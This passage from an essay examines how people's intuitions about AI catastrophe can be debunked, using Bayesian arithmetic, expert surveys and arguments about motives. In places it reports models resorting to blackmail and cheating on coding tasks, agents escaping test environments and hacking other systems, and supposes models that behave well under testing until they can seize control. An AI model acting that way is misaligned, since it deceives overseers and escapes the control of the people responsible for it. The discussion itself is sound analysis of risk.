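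The two sides also interpret the worst behaviour of current models differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say these look like the work of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human, and also rare. S.K. answers that hardly any human would start playing Hitler because of a badly written instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Calling a model's drives "alien" or "human" doesn't help predict much unless someone specifies beforehand which behaviours would count as which.

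### Ignoring the evidence, or expecting it

Gyges turns the complaint about predictions into a debunking argument. Gyges argues that people who expected doom should have become less confident, because strong AI needs so much electricity and computing that it probably can't arise in a random basement, and because human values have turned out to be fairly easy to convey to a language model. They haven't changed their position, so Gyges infers that it isn't based on the evidence.

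A person may remain as alarmed as before because she ignores evidence or because she expected what happened. A critic would have to check her earlier writing to find out which. As training came to need huge data centres, someone who had given the basement scenario as a main reason for alarm should have become less alarmed, but someone who had always expected a large company to build the dangerous system had no reason to. Barnett and colleagues do make this kind of check, and say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly. If that is right, the friendliness of current models should have lowered the two men's estimates of the risk at least somewhat.

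Gyges accepts the same duty and says what would cause more worry. The argument about energy is the least secure, because future algorithms or computers might be much more efficient, and a system might then be able to improve itself very quickly.

### Too weak to try

The main reply to the optimists is that current systems may be unable to do what people fear. S.K. argues that no known model could survive without human help or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. A model that understood this would behave well for now, whatever it would do later. S.K. adds that the best models can probably tell when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

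This reply limits what the record can show, but the record still provides some evidence. Suppose someone considers three possibilities about the systems that today's methods produce: the systems never try to seize control, they try even when they are too weak to succeed, or they try only once they can win. She then sees several years pass without a serious attempt. The table uses invented probabilities to illustrate the reasoning.

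| Possibility | Before | Chance of seeing no attempt | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never try | 60% | 100% | 74% |
| They try even when weak | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| They try only when they can win | 20% | 100% | 25% |

Her total for the two dangerous possibilities falls from 40% to 26%. The quiet years have given her a good reason to be calmer. But they have almost eliminated one danger without reducing the other, so she now mostly fears a system that waits. More quiet years would hardly reduce that fear, and she would need a different kind of evidence.

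Researchers can get some evidence of how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to misbehave by creating an artificial one, such as a simulated company in which it could get away with deception. One commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that people dismiss such experiments as contrived when they produce bad behaviour. The complaint is justified if the same people also cite good behaviour in ordinary use, where the model had no such opportunity, because they are then counting only the evidence that supports their view.

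How far we can trust present experience depends most on whether AI systems change gradually. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AIs are like Microsoft, hard for anyone to shut down but unable to take over the world. AIs at that stage could resist control in some situations but not others, and people would see problems and correct them. Each generation would then be a fairly good guide to the next.

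S.K. responds with the scenario "AI 2027", in which a company also improves its systems step by step. One generation goes wrong without anyone noticing, because the researchers can no longer read its reasoning. A story can't show that this is likely, but this one does show that the optimists' argument requires problems to stay visible as well as small.

### Agents outside their test environments

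By December 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

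We can use these events to test several of the views above by asking what each would have led someone to expect before the news came out.

| View | What it led people to expect | How the disclosures bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's training reliably gives developers what they want | Agents stay where developers put them | Count against it |
| Problems appear early and people fix them | Some agents get out while they are still too weak to do great harm | Fit it so far, if the repairs work |
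| Many different goals favour getting more access | Agents get out when this helps with the task | Fit it if the agents had something to gain |
| Dangerous systems hide until they can win | No visible escapes | Count against it as an account of these agents |

One clear case is enough to show that anyone who thought agents would never leave a test environment was wrong. But the optimism of Barnett and colleagues doesn't depend on that belief. They expected AIs to resist control in some circumstances before they could do so in all of them, and a company that notices a problem, stops and changes its methods is doing roughly what they said people would do. The incidents would count heavily against that optimism if similar escapes continued despite the repairs, or if developers were finding out only long afterwards.

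Alarmed people can point out that the agents crossed a boundary their developers had meant to contain them. How much this supports instrumental convergence depends on why they crossed it. An agent that leaves because it can finish its task faster outside is behaving as the thesis predicts. If it gets out through a badly configured network while trying to do something else, the failure is closer to an ordinary software fault, though it still shows weak containment. S.K.'s argument that models won't try anything until they can succeed fits poorly with the fact that people caught these agents.

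Research on near misses suggests that people will draw opposite lessons from the pause. Some will be reassured that OpenAI saw the problem and acted, while others will notice that the model had only limited access and wonder what it would have done with more. Both should first ask whether the event came close to a catastrophe, since a model can reach the internet and still have no means of doing anything terrible. If it did come close, a few such escapes would justify very little reassurance, as with the worker who has seen three near misses.

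### Alarm that comes from the news

Lehmann introduced her interview with Kaplan by describing two weeks of media "hysteria" about AI. People who became alarmed in those weeks may have been judging by what came easily to mind, as critics say people do after reading a vivid scenario. Journalists report the agents that escape but not the thousands that don't, so readers can't tell whether three escapes occurred in ten million tests or in a thousand, which would be much more worrying.

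But the incidents were real, and how much they should change an estimate depends on how surprising they were. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a woman put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%. She thought there was a 30% chance that agents would break out of a test environment that year, and that such news would raise her estimate to 34%. Then a year without any breakout should have lowered it to 14%, because her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%.

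People often break this rule. Someone who says that good behaviour in weak systems is no evidence of safety can't consistently treat their bad behaviour as strong evidence of danger, unless she thought it very unlikely beforehand. If seeing a breakout would raise her estimate of the danger, not seeing one must lower it, even if only slightly. A calm person makes the same mistake if he cites years of harmless chatbots but dismisses escaped agents because they were only experiments.

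She can also look at when her alarm rose and fell. If it jumped in September and had faded by November, although she had learned nothing new about the agents or the repairs, then much of the change came from the headlines appearing and disappearing. In a quiet month, she could write down in advance what she would conclude from another escape and from a year without one.

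## Money, status and group membership as the source

Films, vivid scenarios and chatbots can influence anyone. Critics also look for causes that affect particular people. For example, an executive may profit from a warning, or a researcher's friends may all share her fear. People make these more personal charges against both those who are alarmed about AI and those who are not.

### What people can gain from alarm

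Andrew Ng lists incentives for doomsaying beyond burdening competitors and exciting investors. Frightening statements are an easy way to get attention. They let a company present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals, and let a legislator promise to save everyone. New safety laws also create customers for businesses that help AI developers comply with them.

Some of these incentives would lead people to lie. An executive who warns of extinction only to raise his company's share price has no intuition of danger to debunk, though his motives are a reason to distrust his testimony.

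Ng also describes how a sincere person could gradually become alarmed about AI. Someone makes a mild statement about its dangers, gets attention or praise, and says something stronger next time. After a few rounds she feels obliged to stay consistent with what she has said. A commentator who wins a following by ridiculing talk of extinction could grow less worried in the same way. In either case, a critic could check whether the person's statements grew stronger when new evidence appeared or when the audience grew.

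The status-anxiety charge, which one guest made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is more speculative. People whose status depends on being clever could lose much of it if machines become cleverer, and they might mistake this threat to themselves for a threat to humanity. That could explain some unease about AI, but a critic would still have to show that it leads people to expect extinction.

### What people can gain from calm

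An engineer with shares in an AI company has an obvious motive to believe AI is safe. If catastrophe were likely, he would be profiting from work that endangers his own children. Investors, professors who train students for the industry, and people who enjoy using chatbots would also find it inconvenient if AI were dangerous.

Ng declares his own interest as a strong supporter of the AI community and open-source software. He adds that anyone's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about the effects of policies. He lists possible causes of alarm without claiming to know which of them influenced any particular person.

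### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

In autumn 2026, AI executives' calls for a slowdown revived the charge that companies promote fears about AI for their own benefit. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of this charge and thinks all three are clearly false. The first is that companies are advertising their product, since an AI capable of killing everyone should also be capable of handling a customer's paperwork. The second is that they are distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism. The third is that they want rules that only a few big, well-connected companies can meet.

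Part of his evidence is that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was discussing with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013 how superintelligence might destroy humanity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

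A desire to promote Anthropic can't have caused a belief that Amodei held before Anthropic existed. It could still affect how often he voices the belief and which policies he thinks follow from it. A company leader may sincerely fear AI and also favour rules that benefit his company.

Alexander also points to people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon says the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more fear in private than they do to the press. If he is right, the executives are playing down their fear in public, whereas someone selling fear would play it up.

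People who give up a fortune to issue a warning are probably not doing it for money. But they may gain attention, which is also on Ng's list. Coxon's post got about 24 million views within two days. The departures can't show how common alarm is inside the companies, because an employee who becomes calmer has no reason to resign and announce it.

Alexander's remaining evidence is that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for deep learning. Hinton is better described as a former insider, since he worked at Google until 2023. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. If the timing of Amodei's views can rule out a financial motive, the timing of LeCun's should count too, since he was already dismissing fears of extinction in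 2023, before he had that company. But he was working for Meta then, so the timing doesn't completely rule out a financial motive.

### The survey of AI researchers

Because a few famous names can't show what researchers in general think, Alexander cites the 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. By his account, it covered 1,580 researchers who had presented at major conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

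AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey method for the 2023 round and says the other rounds were very similar. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, offered payment, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those they contacted, 2,778 people, responded. All of them answered a general question about how good or bad AI's effects would be, and nearly all were also asked one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

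| What respondents gave a probability for | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as an example | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 10% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% |

The organisers assigned the last three questions at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions. Yet the median for catastrophe through loss of control was twice the median for catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, researchers gave a higher figure when the question supplied a cause. Their answers are rough, so a difference between 5% and 10% means little.

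The questions also don't separate extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment, and that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

The organisers found the same 5% median among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result doesn't seem to depend on people worried about AI having been more eager to reply. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions.

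Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even if every researcher who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, more than a thousand people, or about one in twenty of those invited, still gave at least 10%. That share is far smaller than the reported 38% to 51%, but the group is too large to consist only of a handful of executives and their employees.

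Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts cites an experiment that gives this objection some support. People first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%.

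An open-ended question also gives a different impression. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, though more mentioned control or alignment. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and worry more about misinformation, which she considers certain.

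Both surveys are evidence against the idea that company interests are the main cause of alarm. If they were, industry researchers should be clearly more alarmed than academics. RAI UK found the same 3% in both groups, and AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both in 2023.

### Who enters the field, and whom they know

AI professors without company ties also benefit if people think AI might transform or destroy the world, because their subject then looks more important and governments pay for research on important subjects. Comparing professors with company employees therefore can't show the effect of this incentive, since both groups have it.

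People also choose their work partly because of what they already believe. Those who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to study it, which could make the field overestimate its effects, good and bad. Those who expect catastrophe may go into safety research or avoid AI altogether, while those who expect AI to go well may prefer to build it. Self-selection can have a large effect. In 2023 AI researchers gave a mean probability of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, whereas the audience that chose to attend the Harvard talk on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. The Harvard audience was asked a slightly different question more than two years later, so selection explains only part of the gap.

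Alexander's evidence about dates even suggests another cause of alarm, group membership. Amodei was discussing strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013. He later worked at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, with whom he co-wrote a paper on AI safety. Christiano later founded a nonprofit for alignment research and has spoken of 50-50 odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Kokotajlo worked with Alexander on "AI 2027".

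These people may have persuaded one another with good arguments. They may also have made catastrophe seem normal to one another, and a member who came to doubt it might have lost friends. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the conclusion alone. But most of the surveyed researchers don't belong to this circle. Its influence might help explain why Kokotajlo says 80%, but it does little to explain why people who have barely thought about the question say 5%.

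### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

Critics who can't prove that money or friendship shaped a belief may still find it suspicious that the belief suits the person so well. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* explains when such suspicion is reasonable. One example is Connor, a billionaire who would gain greatly if governments abolished income tax. He has studied the arguments and sincerely concluded that taxing income is theft.

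Worsnip distinguishes wishful thinking, which is believing something because one wants it to be true, from motivated reasoning, which is believing something because one wants to hold the belief. Hardly anyone wants AI to destroy humanity, so wishful thinking almost always favours the view that it won't. Motivated reasoning could favour either view, since believing in AI doom may bring someone friends, a cause and a sense of importance.

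Motivated reasoning rarely feels like bias. A person looks harder for evidence on one side, gives it more weight, and finds reasons to dismiss the rest. She then sincerely believes what the surviving evidence seems to support. Psychologists have found the habit in people of every political persuasion and level of education. Worsnip's argument runs:

1. If your belief is suspiciously convenient, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
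2. Evidence of motivated reasoning is some evidence that the belief is irrational.
3. When you get evidence that your belief is irrational, you should become less confident in it.
4. So you should become less confident in a suspiciously convenient belief.

The conclusion is that Connor should be less confident in his belief, which may not mean giving it up. Anyone who shares Dworkin's view will reject step 3 and tell Connor to judge his arguments on their merits. Worsnip replies that nobody can follow this advice reliably, because motivated reasoning makes bad arguments look good to the person who relies on them. If Connor rechecks his arguments, the same motive will affect how he judges them.

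A shareholder in an AI company can roughly estimate how much confidence to lose in her view. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers with no stake in an AI company think catastrophe is unlikely, as do 90 of 100 similar researchers who own shares in one. If the shares cause the difference, about 30 of the 90 would think otherwise without them. A shareholder who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can't tell by introspection whether she is one of the 30, so she should allow a one-in-three chance that her shares decided her view. But as with chatbot users, people who are already calm about AI may be more willing to join a company, so she would need to know whether people become calmer after joining.

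Worsnip adds that some convenient beliefs spare people a hard choice. Someone who opposes government interference in markets and denies that the climate is changing dangerously never has to weigh free markets against the danger. Similarly, someone who dislikes regulation and thinks AI is safe faces no conflict, and neither does someone who already wanted to break up the technology companies and now thinks their product could end the world.

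For the head of an AI company who is alarmed about AI, the most convenient belief is that AI is dangerous but the world is safer if careful people like him build it first. This belief lets him keep running his company while still fearing AI, whereas believing only that AI is dangerous suggests he should stop. Amodei's warnings from 2013 don't make the more convenient belief any less suspect, because it could matter only once he was building AI himself.

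White thinks irrelevant influences matter only as signs of disagreement, and so sees no extra reason to worry when people's opinions line up with their backgrounds. Worsnip disagrees. If opinions about AI follow people's interests, motivated reasoning has probably affected both sides, whereas randomly scattered opinions would suggest at most that one side had reasoned badly. A critic who finds that people who are calm about AI own AI shares and people who are alarmed work for safety charities has a reason to trust both groups less.

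### The likeness to religious prophecy

Some critics see alarm about AI as a kind of religion. They say believers expect the world to end within their lifetimes, a small group claims to understand what is coming, and superintelligence has the powers of a god, whether it saves people or destroys them. These critics argue that religious prophecies of the end have always failed, so this one is no more credible.

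As with films, a resemblance is weak evidence of a cause. But philosophers have asked whether agreeing with unreliable people is itself a reason for doubt. Blanchard (2020), in *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, argues that it sometimes is, because the faults of those who agree with you may suggest that the belief is false or that you formed it badly. Levy (2020), in *When Is Company Unwelcome?*, tries to say when, and counts a match between the content of a belief and the faults of the people who hold it as one sign of trouble. For example, someone who finds that white nationalists share his belief about refugees and crime may wonder whether prejudice has influenced him too.

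In *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, Piovarchy argues that such agreement is rarely a reason for doubt. He distinguishes unreliable people from anti-reliable ones. Someone who calls coin tosses correctly half the time is unreliable, and you learn nothing from his guesses. If he were wrong every time, he would be anti-reliable, and you could win by betting against him. Agreeing with someone counts against the truth of your belief only if that person is anti-reliable.

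A preacher who announced every January for fifty years that the world would end before December would have been wrong every time, but his prophecies would be uninformative rather than anti-reliable. He would make the same announcement whatever was happening in the world, even in a year when it really was about to end, so the likelihood ratio of his prophecy would be 1. We are confident that the world will survive the year because of everything else we know, and we would be just as confident if he kept quiet. To be anti-reliable, he would have to prophesy in safe years and stay silent in dangerous ones, which he could do only if he could tell them apart.

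Piovarchy thinks anti-reliable people are rare, because to be consistently wrong on yes-or-no questions, a person has to respond to the evidence as closely as an expert does. The exceptions usually depend on someone who is reliable. Piovarchy imagines a security guard who hears scientists lecture and believes the opposite of whatever they say. You could learn from the guard by reversing his opinions, but only because the scientists know what they are talking about.

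People who are calm about AI can also be compared to tobacco executives, who insisted for decades that their product was safe and would have said so whether it was or not. Neither the executives' record nor the preacher's shows whether AI is dangerous.

The example of the prophets might still show an alarmed person that she reached her belief in a bad way. Piovarchy accepts that this can happen. If a woman thinks none of her friends likes her, and knows that depression is common and often produces this belief, she should consider whether she is depressed. She should worry because a faulty process is common among people like her and she hasn't yet allowed for it. A man who left a doomsday church, joined a group that worries about AI, and feels the same relief at being one of the few who know has a similar reason to examine himself. An engineer who became alarmed while reading test results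 has much less reason to do so, even if her conclusion sounds like a sermon.

### Calling opponents biased

Critics usually apply these suspicions to other people. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines the habit of dismissing what opponents say by calling them biased, and concludes that we seldom know enough to do this.

It is sometimes easy to tell when a person's interests or loyalties are a reason to discount their opinion. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you hear two young musicians, Kirsten and Aksel, and think Kirsten played much better. The man beside you disagrees, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because you know that parents overrate their children, that he is a parent of one of the players, and that nothing seems to have corrected the bias. If he were a professional judge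 trained to avoid favouritism, you would have to reconsider. A chief executive who says his company's newest model is safe to sell is in much the same position as Aksel's father, but an academic who estimates the chance of AI catastrophe is not, whether the estimate is 5% or 0.1%.

In harder cases people tend to reason in ways that Ballantyne rejects. They may infer that an opponent is biased simply because they think he is wrong, which would let anyone dismiss any disagreement. Or they may argue that one side must be biased and that it isn't theirs. This second argument requires good reason to think themselves unbiased, and psychologists have found that people are bad at judging their own bias.

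People see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency that Emily Pronin and other psychologists call the bias blind spot. One reason is that people judge others by behaviour but themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. The gap persisted even when experimenters let people read or hear what others had been thinking. People also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who knows the same facts and disagrees must have a motive. In a study of American and Canadian students, those who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the US president than those who supported it. People also flatter themselves. In a 1977 survey, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

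Ballantyne compares someone who knows about the blind spot to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can ruin her reasoning while it still seems clear to her, so she needs an oxygen detector, and rechecking her fuel calculations won't help. Likewise, someone alarmed or calm about AI who looks inward and finds no greed or vanity has learned very little. Deliberately arguing against one's own view is among the better remedies, but it can leave people more convinced than before.

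Ordinary theories about other people's motives are unreliable too, and experiments show that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are. The charge that AI executives speak from commercial motives is easy to misuse. If an executive warns of extinction, a critic can say that he is advertising how powerful his product is. If the same executive calls the product safe, the critic can say that he is reassuring customers. If the critic's theory explains both statements equally well, neither supports it. To test the theory, the critic would have to say beforehand what an honest executive would do differently, such as backing rules that would cost his own company more than its rivals.

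Ballantyne thinks that people who can't dismiss their opponents should take the disagreement more seriously and hold their own views less confidently, though he doesn't conclude that everyone is unbiased. He also points to recusal, in which a dean or journal editor steps aside from a decision that affects her interests. An AI company could do something similar by letting outsiders decide whether its systems are safe enough to release. Those outsiders would need to have no shares in the company and careers that don't depend on finding danger.

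## How far to revise a probability of catastrophe

Someone who learns that a film or a salary has shaped her view of AI should usually become less confident in it. If she has put a number on the chance of catastrophe, she also has to decide how far to move it. Probability theory doesn't establish what influenced her, but she can use it to work out what each possible influence would imply for her estimate. It also rules out two tempting reactions, dropping to zero and jumping to 50%.

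### What an intuition is worth as evidence

Bourget and Mendelovici give an example of evidence that turns out to be worthless. Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. He then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A whether or not he was a good student, so Carlos can no longer infer anything about him from the grade.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bob's A was certain either way, so its ratio is 1. If Alice gave As to 60% of her good students and 20% of the others, the ratio would be 3 and an A would be fairly good evidence.

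A feeling of alarm about AI can be evidence of catastrophe if people are more likely to feel it when catastrophe is coming than when it isn't. To revise the starting probability, we convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio of those two likelihoods. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

The starting probability, or prior, is the one a person would give if she set her intuition aside. This is awkward to work out because she already has the intuition. Bourget and Mendelovici point out that people reason this way in other cases. Fred, for example, knows he has no lottery tickets, but he can still say that he would have a 50% chance of winning if he held half of them. Someone who is alarmed about AI can likewise ask how likely she would have been to feel alarmed if AI were harmless.

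### When the cause is known

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. If all you know is that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, and it stays at 90% when you learn that it is also night. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night, because night mattered only by making the sprinkler more likely to be on.

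The cause of an intuition can screen off the intuition in the same way. Suppose an engineer reads some test results and becomes alarmed. If the results are the whole cause of her alarm, anyone who knows the results learns nothing more about AI from hearing that she is alarmed. Suppose the results have a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a prior of 10% to 25%. If she then counts her alarm as further evidence with a ratio of 3, she will reach 50% by using the results twice.

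A film can also be the whole cause of someone's alarm. The alarm then adds no evidence of danger beyond the film, and the film is no evidence either if the studio would have made it whether or not AI was dangerous. The engineer's alarm also adds no evidence beyond her test results, but those results are themselves evidence.

### Two worked examples

The numbers in these examples are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured how often people feel alarmed in worlds that are heading for catastrophe.

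Suppose a woman's prior probability of AI catastrophe is 10%. If her alarm is sensitive to the truth, she has a 60% chance of feeling it if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, so feeling it should raise her probability to 25%. If her alarm comes from an insensitive process, such as watching films that studios would have made anyway, she has a 50% chance of feeling it whether or not catastrophe is coming, so her probability should stay at 10%.

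She doesn't know which process was at work in her, but thinks there is a 70% chance that it was the insensitive one. She has to average over the two:

- If catastrophe is coming, her chance of feeling alarmed is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53.
- If it isn't, her chance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41.

The ratio is now about 1.3 instead of 3, and her probability of catastrophe is 12.6%. If she becomes certain that the process was insensitive, the ratio falls to 1 and her probability returns to 10%.

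Her neighbour also has a prior of 10%, but he feels calm. If his calm is sensitive to the truth, he has a 20% chance of feeling calm when catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance when it isn't. The same arithmetic gives the right-hand column.

| Chance that the process was insensitive | Her probability, given alarm | His probability, given calm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 5.4% |
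| 70% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Complete debunking lowers her estimate by 15 percentage points and raises his by only about six, though in both cases it reverses a threefold change in the odds. Anyone who looks only at the percentage points will therefore think that debunking alarm has more effect than debunking calm.

If the probability that the insensitive process was at work is 70% before her alarm is considered, her estimate is already much closer to 10% than to 25%. The insensitive process produces alarm half the time, whereas the sensitive one, given her prior, produces it only 24% of the time. Her alarm therefore raises the probability that the insensitive process was at work from 70% to 83%. If a critic instead found that films were responsible in 70% of people who are already alarmed, that figure would take her alarm into account, so she should average 25% and 10% with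 weights of 30% and 70%, which gives 14.5%.

### Where the prior comes from

If a critic completely debunks the woman's alarm, she should return to the 10% probability of catastrophe that her other evidence supports. She has lost a reason to expect catastrophe but hasn't gained a reason to rule it out, so she shouldn't drop to zero. She shouldn't move to 50% either, because her other evidence hasn't changed. To push her below 10%, a critic would have to show that people are more likely to feel such alarm when AI is safe than when it is dangerous.

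This assumes that the influence didn't also affect her prior. If she saw *The Terminator* at the age of ten, it may have shaped her idea of machines long before she estimated any probability. Suppose films had already tripled her odds by the time she settled on a prior of 10%. Without them, her prior would have been 3.6%. She has then counted the films twice, once in the prior and once in the alarm, so removing their influence completely lowers her probability from 25% to 3.6%.

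Her neighbour could have the opposite problem. If years of using harmless chatbots had cut his odds of catastrophe to a third of what they had been, leaving him at 10%, his probability without that experience would have been 25%. Removing an unjustified influence could therefore leave him more worried than she is. But those years are still weak evidence, so he would then have to lower his probability by as much as they justify.

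People can check whether their prior rests on another intuition by writing down their reasons for it. "Most new technologies haven't killed everyone" is a reason that others can examine, even if they would choose a different comparison. If someone can say only that 10% feels about right, she is relying on a second intuition, and a critic can question its origin too.

### Counting one source five times

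People alarmed about AI often take others' alarm as support for their own. How much it should count depends on how the others came to be alarmed.

Suppose five people are alarmed about AI and each one's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they became alarmed independently, the ratios multiply to 243 and raise a prior of 10% to about 96%. If all five got their alarm from the same lecture and would have agreed with whatever the lecturer told them, they count as one source and raise the prior only to 25%. If three heard one lecturer and two heard another who had reached the same view independently, they count as two sources and raise it to 50%.

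The same reasoning applies to five colleagues who are calm about AI risk. If each one's calm has a likelihood ratio of one-third and they became calm independently, together they lower a 10% probability of catastrophe to about 0.046%. If they are all repeating their manager, they lower it only to 3.6%.

Debunking is also more powerful when people share a source. If a critic shows that one of five independent people was misled, the opinions of the other four still raise the probability from 10% to 90%. If all five relied on one lecturer, the critic can discredit all their opinions at once by showing that the lecturer knew nothing about AI.

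*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people in a Harvard audience who answered a survey both before and after hearing Nate Soares, a co-author of the study, speak for about 13 minutes and answer challenges for about 35 minutes. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates of the risk, 29 raised them. Someone who wasn't there shouldn't count these as 29 independent pieces of evidence, because everyone had heard the same speaker.

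The study's likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this shift compares the hypothesis that the event tended to raise people's estimates with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move either way. It is strong evidence that the event changed minds, but not evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The change was smaller than the rise in the median from 50% to 70% suggests. People chose among seven ranges, 61% of them stayed in the same one, and the mean rose by only about six points.

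Those who had heard a little about the arguments raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. We should expect this if the experts had already taken the arguments into account, because hearing an argument again is no reason to revise further. But we should also expect it if a good speaker easily sways newcomers, and the newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most.

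### When both intuitions go

If critics debunk both the woman's alarm and her neighbour's calm, the two agree at 10%, but only because they had the same prior. If his prior had been 1%, his calm would have lowered it to about 0.3%, and debunking that calm would return him to 1%, a tenth of her figure. Someone with a 10% prior who had given both intuitions equal weight would already have been at 10% and would stay there.

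To get any further, they need explicit arguments and observations. These seem safer from debunking, and Yudkowsky explains why in his essay. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each making a surprising claim about rocks. We should trust the geologist far more if both merely assert their claims, but only slightly more once both have produced equally good technical cases with references that check out.

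Yudkowsky's explanation is that the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and experts believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is evidence only because it suggests that good arguments exist. Once we know the arguments, they screen off the expert:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The arguments screen off an arguer's childhood fear of robots in the same way.

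Yudkowsky admits that the equation never holds perfectly. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out. Judging whether one step follows from another may also require intuitions that take decades of experience to acquire. In the comments, he says his advice fails for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that someone who tries to check them all will do even worse than someone who tries to choose an authority.

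Robin Hanson objects in the comments that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences able to understand them, and that the arguments they give are often a small part of what convinced them. A more recent commenter adds that a single flaw can ruin an argument, so someone who can check only parts of it may miss the flaw and be convinced by a persuasive crank.

Hanson's objection matters most for debunking, because if someone arguing about AI states only a fraction of their reasons, the rest may be intuitions, and the origins of those intuitions matter again. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts.

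Even an openly stated premise may rest on intuition. Koçak and colleagues analyse an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares controlling superintelligence for ever to building a perpetual motion machine. He says it would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Yann LeCun argues that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these will work like spam filters. A reader can inspect both arguments, but whether she accepts that safety requires bug-free software, or that the assistants will keep up with manipulative AI, may depend on the same alarm or calm that a critic has just debunked.

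### Arguments found afterwards

People also look for arguments to defend what they already feel. An argument for alarm or calm about AI isn't worthless just because its author already felt that way and welcomed it. Similarly, seeing red apples still supported Gabby's belief about them, even though a cosmic event had already fixed that belief.

Gabby's case is easy because anyone can see that an apple is red. Someone defending an intuition about AI has to judge the argument for it herself, and the intuition may make that argument seem better than it is.

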